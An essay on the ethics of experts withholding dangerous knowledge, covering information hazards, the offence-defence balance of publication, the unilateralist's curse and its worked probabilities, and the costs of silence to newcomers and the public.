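# Why influential experts stay silent about dangerous technical knowledge, and what their silence costs others

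## What is withheld, by whom, and what the argument claims

Some experts who understand a danger well choose to say little about it in public, because an open description could help somebody bring it about. Biologists who study pandemics and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) do this, as nuclear physicists did before them. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), gave this kind of risk its usual name, which many people now shorten to "infohazard". Critics of the practice accept that such risks exist, but object that silence also does damage and that the silent expert seldom suffers it.

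Suppose a graduate student decides to work on preventing engineered pandemics. At a conference she asks a senior researcher which threat matters most, and he says he cannot discuss it. She now has to choose a project, perhaps a career, without knowing what the problem is. She also cannot tell whether he is holding back a real danger, a half-formed worry or nothing much. One biosecurity expert described a similar difficulty in *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. As a newcomer, the expert had struggled even to define the problem because colleagues would not spell it out.

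### The argument for keeping quiet

The senior researcher's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Some true information would enable somebody to do great harm.
2. Nobody can take a publication back.
3. When a prominent person speaks, more people hear the information and more of them take it seriously.
4. The public gains less from hearing it than it stands to lose, once one weighs each possible harm by its probability.
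5. The expert should therefore keep quiet.

In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) defend nearly every step of this argument. They wrote for people relatively new to the field, and a course on pandemics adapted their text. To illustrate irreversibility, they note that twenty-four people may each think of a dangerous idea and keep it to themselves, but if the twenty-fifth talks, the idea is out for good. In weighing benefit against harm, they point out that a weakness in a biological system is usually far harder to fix than a flaw in software. The most useful defences, such as cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that makers can adapt quickly, also work against many threats at once, so learning the details of one threat would often not change what a person planned to do.

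The premise about prominence has the least support. The nearest thing to evidence in the guidance is a 1999 email from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda. He wrote that the group took an interest in biological weapons only after its enemies had drawn attention to them by "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply". So talk by credible people can point an attacker towards a weapon. But this is a single email, and it concerns an enemy's repeated public warnings, which are very different from one scientist's lecture. Part of the attraction was also the claim that such weapons were easy to make. One expert whom 80,000 Hours interviewed has the same worry but draws the opposite lesson, that a sober account of how slow, costly and difficult the work is would put attackers off.

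Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only with two further assumptions. One is that the harm is *counterfactual*, meaning that disclosure adds harm beyond what would have happened anyway. If somebody else will publish the same idea next year, the expert's silence delays its publication by a year. Bakerlee and Alexanian grant that somebody will probably talk in the end, but answer that the delay may be long and valuable. They note that Charles Darwin arrived at natural selection some twenty years before Alfred Russel Wallace did.

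The argument also assumes that the audience is the public, since its fourth premise compares the benefits and harms of telling the public. That comparison does not settle whether to tell one student over coffee. With only one listener, the speaker's fame hardly matters, and the remaining risk is that the student will repeat the information or misuse it. Bakerlee and Alexanian take that risk seriously even in small, trusted groups, because organisations are bad at judging who deserves trust. They cite Aldrich Ames, the American intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, and, as an alleged case, Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom investigators blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. They concede that any single discussion is unlikely to do significant harm, but they defend a norm of caution because a great many careless discussions could together do a lot of harm. This is a respectable form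 of argument, but it means that the student bears a definite loss for the sake of a rule whose benefit, if there is one, is spread over thousands of conversations.

### The counter-claim

The opposing claim is that silence also harms people other than the expert who stays silent. Economists distinguish a *private cost*, which a choice imposes on the person who makes it, from a *social cost*, which it imposes on everyone together. The senior researcher bears almost no private cost when he declines to answer, but the student may lose months. If she picks the wrong project as a result, the people whom a better project would have protected go without that protection, and neither he nor they will ever know it.

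Defenders of caution admit much of this. Bakerlee and Alexanian write that caution limits coordination, constrains new thinking and makes it harder for newcomers to understand what is going on. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post from inside the effective altruism movement (whose members try to work out how to do the most good), describes a culture in which juniors defer to seniors without understanding their reasons. Its examples include young researchers who crowd onto a few approved projects and advocates who cannot tell officials all their reasons for a policy. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, add that caution also creates safety risks, because people who have not been warned are more likely to misuse something by accident and those who would respond to an attack are less prepared for it.

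These critics accept that some true information is dangerous, but they dispute the fourth premise because weighing the benefit of publishing against the harm can easily leave out what silence does to a field over ten or twenty years. Bostrom, whom cautious researchers often cite, wrote that the dangers of ignorance are often greater than those of knowledge. He also suggested that the strongest reason for uncompromising openness may itself be an information hazard, namely the risk that convenient exceptions would wear away fragile norms of truthful reporting.

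### Terms

Bostrom defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A mild example is revealing the ending of a detective film to someone who hasn't seen it. The definition excludes false information and doesn't require the harm to outweigh the good. Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways knowledge can hurt, not to assess how common or serious they are, and he thought that in many cases the best response to such a hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. Calling something an infohazard is therefore not in itself a reason to withhold it, although people often use the word as if it were.

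He sorts the hazards first by the form in which information travels. Three of these forms matter most here, and a school exam can illustrate all three.

- A *data hazard* lies in specific details. The answer sheet is one.
- An *idea hazard* lies in a general thought that needs no details. If a student hears that the teacher reuses old questions, she can do the rest herself.
- An *attention hazard* arises when somebody points to a thing that was public all along. Old papers have stood in the school library for years and nobody has opened them. Then the head teacher puts up a notice forbidding students to consult them.

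The notice also shows why clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who sees someone trying to hide something may infer that it is worth finding. Bostrom's other forms are the template hazard, in which people imitate a bad example; the signalling hazard, in which an act sends a message about the person who performs it; and the evocation hazard, in which vivid wording provokes reactions that a dry report would not. He then sorts the hazards again by their effects, which include stronger enemies, failing markets, spoiled surprises and the general dangers of technological progress.

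The word "infohazard" has caused trouble because it covers two kinds of harm. *What are information hazards?* points out that a spoiler harms only the person who learns it, whereas a weapon design harms other people. *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* proposed a separate word for information that helps the average person who hears it but does damage once many people know it, and its writer settled on *exfohazard*. For example, each driver who learns of a shortcut through a quiet village saves ten minutes, but the villagers get the traffic. Nearly everything that experts withhold for safety is an exfohazard, though most of them still say "infohazard".

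*Dual-use knowledge* serves both protective and harmful ends. A list of the houses on a street that are empty in August helps the neighbour who waters the plants, but it would also help a burglar. Lewis and colleagues stress that biology has no clear line between the two. An account of how a common medicine works could help somebody evade it, and an alarming result may protect people if it prompts others to build a defence.

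*Tacit knowledge* is skill and judgement that people learn by practice and personal contact and find hard to write down. A bread recipe gives the quantities but not the feel of dough that has been kneaded enough. Lewis and colleagues list such skill, along with money, time and equipment, among the things that limit who can use dangerous information to cause harm. But if much of a field's competence is never written down, a newcomer also cannot make up for the silence of senior people by reading more.

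Experts also choose how much to hold back. A researcher who publishes an outline but keeps the code withholds less than one who will not name the subject. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) describes a scale for software that runs from the idea alone, through outline papers, detailed papers, training data, trained models and source code, to a finished product. Each step towards the product lowers the skill needed for misuse.

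### Silences that look alike

From where the student sits, a refusal looks the same whatever lies behind it. The argument above justifies only one kind.

That kind is *voluntary silence on grounds of danger*. The expert is free to speak, judges that speaking would do more harm than good, and usually answers to nobody for that judgement. The silence can be partial. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends that research organisations share what they learn as far as possible. But a team that believes it has built a conscious system, it says, should generally keep the full technical details from the public, since others might copy the system and mistreat it. Sufficiently sensitive information would go only to vetted experts and authorities.

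Under *state classification*, a government decides by law what is secret and punishes those who reveal it, so the researcher's own opinion of the danger matters little. One of the experts in the 80,000 Hours interviews explained that a scientist on a government contract who discovers a new vulnerability may have to treat it as secret under an official guide, even though she thought of it herself. Outside such contracts, research is often presumed to be open. Lewis and colleagues recount that the United States government concluded in 1985 that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. A university biologist who keeps quiet is therefore usually doing so by choice.

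*Trade secrecy* protects income. Firms keep their methods from competitors through non-disclosure agreements and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving, whether or not disclosure would endanger anyone. But a firm can easily describe this secrecy in the language of safety. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that interested parties could use "responsible release" as a loophole for suppressing findings that threaten their money or standing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) raises the same concern and proposes that a committee of named people sign a form for each restriction, stating who might misuse the material, how likely and how bad the misuse would be, whether a partial release would do, and when to review the decision. Such a form would at least let an outsider tell a safety decision from a commercial one, but the student at the conference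 has no such record to consult.

*Fear of public attack* also keeps people quiet, in this case to protect themselves. Bostrom observes that serious academics may avoid subjects that attract cranks, for fear of looking like cranks. He also cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts of their meetings would be published. A researcher who expects ridicule or a hostile newspaper story has a good reason to say nothing, and calling the subject too dangerous to discuss is a more dignified explanation than admitting that fear.

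Experts often stay silent for even more ordinary reasons. Another expert told 80,000 Hours that people refrain from accusing a country of running a biological weapons programme mostly because they hope to work with that country later. In a comment under *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, the head of a biosecurity grants programme listed the time that transparency takes, relations with future donors and public relations as obstacles to openness unrelated to hazardous information. Motives can also be mixed, as when an employee sincerely fears misuse of a product and her salary depends on keeping it secret. It would be wrong to assume either bad faith or a dangerous secret whenever an expert declines to answer.

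### Two questions, and what could answer them

According to *Information hazard*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the right way to treat such information depends partly on one's moral views and partly on what suppression achieves. The moral part will stay in dispute, but the factual part comes down to whether silence prevents harm and what people lose when nobody tells them.

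The question about prevented harm is much harder to answer, because an attack that never took place leaves no record. As Hagendorff remarks of his own subject, not much can be known about what is not public. Lost time and abandoned projects are easier to find because somebody can describe them. A reader may therefore wrongly take the lack of visible attacks as proof that silence works, or the many complaints as proof that it does not.

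Each kind of evidence reaches only part of the problem:

- Theory can identify the conditions under which silence does more good than harm, but it cannot supply the numbers.
- Historical cases tell what followed a particular disclosure or a particular secret. They rarely tell what would have followed the opposite choice.
- Natural experiments, in which a law or an accident imposes or lifts secrecy on some people and spares others, come closer to cause and effect, though mostly for things that researchers can count, such as patents and papers.
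- Controlled experiments give information to some participants and withhold it from others at random. They can isolate the effect of access on a task, and the task is always a stand-in for the real danger.
- Surveys and interviews record what people inside a field believe they have lost. The respondents cannot judge the danger of things that they have never seen.
- The practice of research organisations reveals which compromises between secrecy and openness people can live with from day to day, whether or not those compromises stop anyone from doing harm.

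## Theory: when speaking does more harm than good

An expert who wonders whether to publish a dangerous idea has, in principle, one sum to do:

*value of speaking = benefit − (added probability of catastrophe × size of the catastrophe)*

To compare the benefit of speaking with the harm, an expert must measure both in the same unit, such as expected lives. She should speak if the benefit minus the harm is positive and keep quiet if it is negative.

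Suppose that the catastrophe would kill 1,000,000 people, and that publishing would save 3 lives on average because hospitals would prepare a little better. If publishing raises the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, it causes 10 expected deaths, and staying silent is better. If it raises the probability by 1 in 1,000,000, it causes 1 expected death, and publishing is better. Nobody can measure the increase precisely enough to tell these two cases apart, because there is no long run of similar publications from which to count how many ended in disaster. Two careful people could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten.

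An expert who cannot choose between the two figures has to take a weighted average of them, and the higher one dominates that average. Silence becomes the better choice once she gives the higher figure a weight of more than about 22 per cent. Experts who follow this calculation can therefore stay silent on only a modest suspicion that the higher figure is right.

The benefit is just as uncertain, though, which a fixed figure of 3 lives doesn't show. A warning might prompt somebody to build a defence that stops the catastrophe. If it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, it saves 10 lives in expectation, equal to the expected deaths from publication on the pessimistic figure. An expert who counts the worst possible misuse but only a modest benefit, such as a few better-prepared hospitals, has biased the comparison towards silence.

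In the extreme case, speaking may have no benefit at all. Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is Too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, imagines somebody who finds a way to kill all life on Earth at a stroke. He argues that spreading the method would be wrong, because nobody could ever rightly use it and there is no other reason to spread it. He admits that he has no argument to offer a reader who ranks freedom of information above everything its use might destroy. His claim that there is no other reason is weak, because people who know that a method exists can act on that knowledge without using the method, for example by guarding the materials it needs. The argument therefore applies only to dangers where a warning would not help, and an expert who relies on it has to show that this is true of the danger she knows about.

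### Attackers and defenders

In international relations, the *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply the idea to scientific knowledge in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asking whether a publication gives more help to people who want to cause harm or to people who want to prevent it. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public oversight, so research may fail their test and still be worth publishing.

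Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they could use it. Some attackers never read the scientific literature, and others lack the money, equipment or skill to apply what they read. Defensive work can also help attackers. For example, the design of a detector can show how to evade it. Publication therefore matters most to people of middling ability, who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Releasing finished code instead of only an insight moves the zone towards less skilled people.

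The same two questions apply to defenders, along with three others: how many people will start looking for a solution once they hear of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

The answers vary widely between fields. A software company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users receive the patch through automatic updates. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so an attacker may well find one without help. This makes a reasonable case for publishing a software flaw once the company has had time to fix it.

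Locks take longer to fix than software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the custom of his own field, computer security, where people expect to publish such findings.

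Nuclear engineering knowledge favours offence even more. In the 1960s, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge would have helped a country build a bomb but not a better bunker. Biological knowledge can help both attackers and defenders. The case for publishing it is stronger if scientists can develop a treatment in reasonable time, but some viruses have resisted every attempt at a vaccine.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly to warn AI researchers against borrowing the customs of software security. They argued that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. In their example, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it would require monitoring private calls and would flag innocent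 ones. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. Their AI examples all date from 2019, and they called the analysis preliminary.

An expert can often answer the framework's questions even when she cannot put a number on the danger. She may have no idea whether the added risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, but she probably knows whether a remedy exists and who would have to install it. She has a respectable case for silence if there is no remedy and attackers could use the idea but not discover it, but not if she merely feels uneasy and has never asked these questions. The framework does not estimate the added risk or provide weights for combining the answers.

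### Who would find it anyway

The chance of rediscovery can be enough to change the verdict. In the pessimistic case above, speaking led to 10 expected deaths. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the people who would misuse the idea will work it out for themselves, speaking adds harm only in the remaining 10 per cent of cases. The expected deaths it causes then fall to 1, fewer than the 3 it is expected to prevent.

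But if there is also a 90 per cent chance that defenders would have found the idea without help, the benefit of publishing falls from 3 lives to 0.3, and staying silent is again the better choice. The argument that "they would find it anyway" therefore depends on whether "they" are attackers or defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the defenders against some misuses of AI are large technology companies with their own research teams, which may need the published paper less than anyone. They also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. Many less capable people would need the paper even if a government's scientists did not.

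A rival researcher who publishes, by contrast, informs attackers and defenders at once. Delaying that moment by staying silent is useful if defences are improving in the meantime for other reasons, but it may do harm if the danger is growing while nobody prepares for it.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard the chance that rivals will publish anyway. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They worry that if every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, together they will make that expectation true. This is the right question for a journal or a professional body, which can set a rule for many people. It is less convincing for a lone expert who cannot bind anybody else. If three rival groups are going to publish in the spring, her silence over the winter protects nobody after that.

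### The size of the audience

One premise of the case for silence was that prominent people do more damage when they speak. This is true when their larger audience adds risk but no one who could build a defence. Suppose only a few dozen specialists could build one, and all of them read a technical journal with 1,000 readers. Suppose also that each additional person who hears the idea adds 1 in 10 billion to the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 1,000,000 people. An article in the journal then causes 0.1 expected deaths. If a famous scientist describes the same idea in an interview that reaches 100,000 people, the interview causes 10 expected deaths. The benefit is 3 expected lives saved in either case, because the specialists need to hear the idea only once.

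The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The benefit of speaking levels off once the people who can help know, while the risk keeps growing with the audience. A well-known expert may also make each listener more dangerous, since an attacker can learn from the expert's warning which of many undeveloped ideas is worth pursuing.

The pattern reverses when the defence depends on many people acting. If millions of people have to change a password, or voters have to press a reluctant government for money, a famous expert can help a lot by reaching them.

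Even where fame does raise the risk, the calculation supports speaking to a smaller audience and gives little reason for complete silence. Suppose a student asks a senior researcher over coffee which threat matters most. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his answer reaches 100,000 people through her, telling her leads to about 0.01 expected deaths. He would have to think her future work almost worthless for silence to be the better choice. The risks add up over many such conversations, but so do the benefits.

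### When several people know

The discussion so far has been about a single expert who knows a secret. Often several people know it, and any of them can reveal it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that such a group will reveal too much even if every member means well.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a hypothetical team of vaccine researchers who have accidentally made a deadly virus that spreads through the air. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. His judgement may be no worse than his colleagues' on average. But when any one person can act, the most optimistic person decides, and that person is likely to have made a mistake. Similarly, the winning bidder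 in an auction is the one who valued the object most highly, and has often overvalued it. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and the paper calls the version for well-meaning people who can act alone the *unilateralist's curse*.

In the mathematical model, a release has a true value *V*, which is negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows *V*. Each person sees it with a random error, independent of everyone else's, and releases the information if it looks positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors and *N* people know the secret, the probability that at least one of them wrongly releases something harmful is

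*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a typical error is as large as the harm itself. One person acting alone then releases the information with probability 0.16. The probability that at least one person releases it rises to 0.58 with five people and 0.82 with ten, even though each person is no more likely to release it than before.

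The model also applies when any member of the group can block a release that would do good, with a true value of +1. The most pessimistic person then decides the outcome. In a group of five, the probability that the useful information gets out is only 0.42. Bostrom and colleagues include such blocking under the same name, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

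| People who know | Harmful release goes ahead if any one can release it | Useful release goes ahead if any one can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

People who urge caution tend to cite the middle column. The right-hand column deserves as much attention, because a lot of cautious advice creates vetoes. A researcher who consults four trusted colleagues and publishes only if none objects has given each of them a veto. A laboratory does the same if every co-author, the employer and the funder must agree before it publishes.

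These figures depend heavily on the experts' errors being independent. If five experts trained under the same professor and share all his mistakes, they behave like one person, and the probability of a harmful release falls back to 0.16. Real groups lie somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors.

In the model, if five well-meaning people are each free to release something worth +1, the probability that at least one will do so is 0.9999. Anyone who thinks a field is too quiet about useful knowledge therefore needs another explanation for its lasting silence. Perhaps colleagues can block one another, or they share the same mistaken fear, or speaking harms the speaker in a way unrelated to the public good.

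### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* as a remedy. Under this principle, someone who acts for the common good, and who could release or block something alone, should become less willing to do so, enough that the group would no longer lean towards acting or towards blocking if everyone in the same position did likewise. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to achieve this.

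The obvious approach is for the members to share their evidence and reasoning, which may bring them to agree. But when the information is dangerous, telling people may be the very act in dispute. Each person consulted can also release the secret. If a group of five consults five others, the probability of release in the table rises from 0.58 to 0.82, unless the newcomers agree beforehand to accept the group's decision.

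Another way needs no conversation. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than her own estimate, since she knows that winning is a sign of having guessed too high. In the same way, an expert can demand more than a barely positive estimate before she speaks. The working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, sets out how to find the right threshold *T*. One chooses the *T* that maximises the average, over all possible true values *V*, of

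*V* × [1 − (1 − *F*(*V* − *T*))^*N*]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one person's estimate exceeds the threshold. If true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. With four people, raising the threshold to 1 cuts the chance that a release worth −1 goes ahead from about half to about 9 per cent. It also raises the chance that a release worth +1 does not go ahead from almost zero to about 6 per cent.

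*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, extends this reasoning. Suppose a paper is equally likely to do good or harm, and five experts each have a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly which it would do. One of them thinks it would do good. Her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If they do so because each judged the paper harmful, the chance that she is right is about 4 per cent, so she should stay silent too. But the others can reason in the same way and stay silent whatever they think. She would then learn nothing from their silence and should trust her own judgement.

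Experts can escape this circle if each one who favours publishing does so only some of the time. With fifteen experts, the right frequency is about 15 per cent. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper then appears about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if each expert follows her own opinion. A majority vote among the same fifteen people would do much better, going wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

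Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can carry out such calculations, and their remaining proposal is less demanding. Members of the group keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule for choosing the decider removes the bias. Even if the tallest person decides, the risk of a harmful release falls to that of one person acting alone. A majority vote does better, because extreme opinions in either direction don't determine the result. Under the table's assumptions, five people voting would approve a release worth −1 about 3 per cent of the time and reject one worth +1 equally rarely. If nobody can organise a vote, each person can try to imagine the result, and people can follow a law or established custom where one already settles such questions.

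This is a good argument for deciding as a group, and the group may vote to speak, though people sometimes cite it as an argument for silence. Someone who keeps quiet because one anxious colleague objected, when most of the group would have published, breaks the principle as much as the man at the conference did.

### Objections to conformity

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument, which is that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Presumably most of the others with access thought he should not, so if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

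They reply that people may remember the defiant acts that turned out well and forget the ones that turned out badly. They also reply that one could widen the imagined electorate to include outsiders, many of whom would have voted for the leak. This second reply concedes too much, because if a person may choose the voters after deciding what result he wants, the principle no longer restrains him. When the knowledge is dangerous, outsiders would also have to vote on something they have not seen.

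A better answer, from a comment under another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that the model assumes everyone in the group is trying to serve the common good and disagrees only about the facts. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had a part in what the papers revealed, so their silence was poor evidence about the public interest, and Ellsberg had little reason to defer to it. Similarly, if a company's staff all agree that its research is too dangerous to publish, the weight of their agreement depends on whether they are trying to serve the common good.

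More broadly, the post argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of losing funding or promotion, and that a moral principle of conformity would add to it. Weapons technology plainly calls for caution, but the post's writer thinks that its dangers are well understood and that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that instinctive conformity may already correct for the curse, in which case a deliberate correction would be a second one.

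Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would make matters worse in a group that already leans against acting alone. They suspect that modern science has little or no such leaning, because it rewards originality. That may be right for science as a whole, but it is much less plausible for a small field where junior researchers already defer to senior ones about what they may discuss, as some insiders describe biosecurity. Whether the principle helps therefore depends on how far a given field already leans against acting alone.

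Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks society has already dealt with the curse in many areas. His example is a chemist whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She is competing with many others, so her optimism may well be a mistake. He thinks she should still pass the drug on, because later testing is designed to catch such mistakes. Most entrepreneurs also fail, but society gains from letting them try. He argues that the curse matters for very rare but enormous disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where no such safeguards exist. The most alarming information hazards meet all these conditions. Most of what experts decline to discuss is probably less unusual, and someone else can still catch an error later.

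### Tests of the curse

Some indirect evidence suggests that real people can be shrewder than the model assumes. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites an experiment in which mock jurors took some account of when their own vote would be decisive, and a study of federal auctions in which firms largely avoided the winner's curse.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tests the curse directly in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. Some experiments gave written scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. In others, members of the public played games for money.

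One of the games used two boxes. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of that game, describes the rules. One box holds a prize, and each player receives a private clue about which one, along with the probability that the clue is right. The group opens box A unless even one player insists on box B. Everyone wants the same thing, so any mistakes come from judgement, not selfishness.

The participants usually acted too often. As the model assumes, they tended to act when the option looked only slightly better on their own evidence, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad result, and sometimes held back from an option that looked good. This fear of responsibility reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

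A handful of experts who share a dangerous secret are in that position. The experiments therefore confirm the curse in general but suggest that it is weaker in the small, anxious groups where people most often invoke it. However, responding to a written scenario is very different from deciding whether to publish in real life, and nobody's career or safety depended on these choices.

### The case for openness

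The best-known argument for openness about a dangerous technology came from the physicist Niels Bohr, who had advised the American atomic bomb project. In 1944 he urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was ready. In 1950 he published a letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world". He believed secrecy about such a weapon would make governments suspicious of one another, which would drive them into an arms race. He also thought no agreement to control the weapon could last unless each country could see what the others were doing.

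By Bohr's reasoning, silence can itself make a catastrophe more likely, and the expert should count that risk against keeping quiet. Suppose that speaking adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a disaster that would kill 1,000,000 people, while secrecy adds 1 in 50,000 to the chance of an equally deadly war. Silence then adds 20 expected deaths and speaking adds 10, not counting the ordinary benefits of publishing. These probabilities are no easier to measure than the earlier ones, but leaving one out treats it as zero.

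Bohr's argument for openness applies less well to individual scientists than to governments. He had in mind a few states and a weapon whose factories were too large to hide from an inspector. Each country would reveal its own work and see the others' in return. A biologist who posts a method online gets nothing back from the people who might misuse it. A country can also calm a suspicious neighbour by disclosing that a programme exists and how far it has gone, without publishing instructions for copying it.

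MadHatter (2023) makes a more radical case for openness in the LessWrong post *My Mental Model of Infohazards*. MadHatter argues that secrets leak, so in the long run either everyone knows a thing or at most one person does. Keeping it within a privileged group only gives that group power. MadHatter also claims that nothing can be very dangerous once everybody knows how it works, because every dangerous process has some step that limits its speed, and a government that knows about that step can regulate it. On this view, anyone who holds a secret that others also know should warn the authorities and then publish it.

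Steven Byrnes challenged MadHatter's ninety-day rule in the comments. In his example, somebody finds an easy way to cause a new pandemic with equipment that anyone can buy, and tells the health authorities. They answer that there is nothing specific to regulate, and that they have been working on pandemic defence in general for decades. Byrnes asked what the person would gain by publishing after ninety days, the usual delay for software flaws. MadHatter settled on ninety days "plus or minus a few decades", depending on conscience, which in practice abandons the rule.

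Byrnes makes the stronger argument here. The slow step in a process may be patience or practice, which officials cannot control. The claim about leaks is also weaker than it looks, because a secret kept for thirty years may outlast the danger. One commenter on *My Mental Model of Infohazards* distinguished hazards that nobody can mitigate from those that somebody can, and added that a person acting alone cannot tell which kind she has found. This is a reason to tell a responsible authority first and decide later whether to publish.

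A narrower version of the argument still holds. Legislators cannot regulate a danger that nobody will describe to them, and voters will not support rules whose purpose they do not understand. Byrnes himself favours telling the public what uranium enrichment is and why it matters, but opposes anything that would let millions of people do it in their garages. To regulate a danger, officials need to know which step to control and the public needs to understand the danger in outline, but neither needs instructions for producing it.

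## Theory: the costs that the silent expert does not bear

Even when everyone in a field means well, they may stay quiet about useful knowledge, because speaking burdens the speaker and mostly benefits other people. An expert who considers only whether publishing is worth her while can therefore make a choice that is sensible for her but bad overall, even when the subject is safe.

Holden Karnofsky gave an unusually frank account of such a decision in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* (2017), where he explained why he had come to expect less from public discussion and to see greater drawbacks in it. He co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public, and later ran Open Philanthropy, which at the time mainly advised one wealthy couple's foundation on its grants.

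### A change of mind

In 2007 Karnofsky called large foundations that kept their reasoning confidential "a gigantic pile of the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". He believed useful knowledge was scattered so widely that nobody could predict who would have it, so a funder should publish its thinking in detail and invite everyone to criticise it. He also thought foundations risked little by publishing, because they do not answer to the public.

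Ten years later Karnofsky could hardly think of a time when a public comment from an unexpected person had raised an important new point and changed his mind. Valuable criticism came instead from a few people who followed the work closely and usually had some relationship with the organisation. He had also learned how much a good reputation helps in hiring staff and reaching experts. He thought some people look for remarks to quote in bad faith, and that many others never correct the impression such quotations leave. A careless post could also damage relations with the insiders whose criticism he valued most.

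Karnofsky also had less time. His *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016) reports that two blog posts on why the risks of advanced AI deserved philanthropic money took more than 70 hours of his time, besides other people's, and still gave only a broad outline of his reasons. Public explanations had come to require more work partly because of a choice Open Philanthropy had made. It used to write one document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public. It then handed the public version to separate staff, which freed its grant officers for other work but meant that each public explanation took extra labour and no longer helped anyone inside the organisation.

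Open Philanthropy retreated from openness gradually. In 2014 it wrote that it no longer found other foundations' silence puzzling, though it still judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the drawbacks. In 2016 it stopped writing in detail about every grant, but expected to keep publishing far more than other funders. In November 2025, after Karnofsky had left, it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), it wrote that its early transparency "didn't scale well" and that openness is now one value among several.

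Karnofsky himself raised a less flattering explanation, that he valued public discussion when he was an outsider who needed information and values it less now that he can usually get what he wants by asking. He thought this was part of the truth but less important than his other reasons. One commenter doubted that anyone could rank his own motives so neatly, because many people lose interest in being corrected as they grow older and more influential, and they explain the change in various ways. Karnofsky answered that his reasons were his best guess. However much this motive mattered, it weakens his case as a guide for others, because an insider's easy access to information doesn't help the people who still lack it.

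He was uneasy about those people too. He remembered being frustrated that he could not learn how important institutions thought, and wondered how the next generation of informed critics would develop "if all substantive conversations are happening offline".

### What readers lose

Most of Karnofsky's reasons concern what Open Philanthropy gains or loses. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* pointed this out the day after it appeared. The commenter wrote that academics publish partly to get feedback and build a reputation, but also to spread knowledge. As somebody becomes more expert, she gains less and loses more by publishing, but her readers gain more because she has more to teach them.

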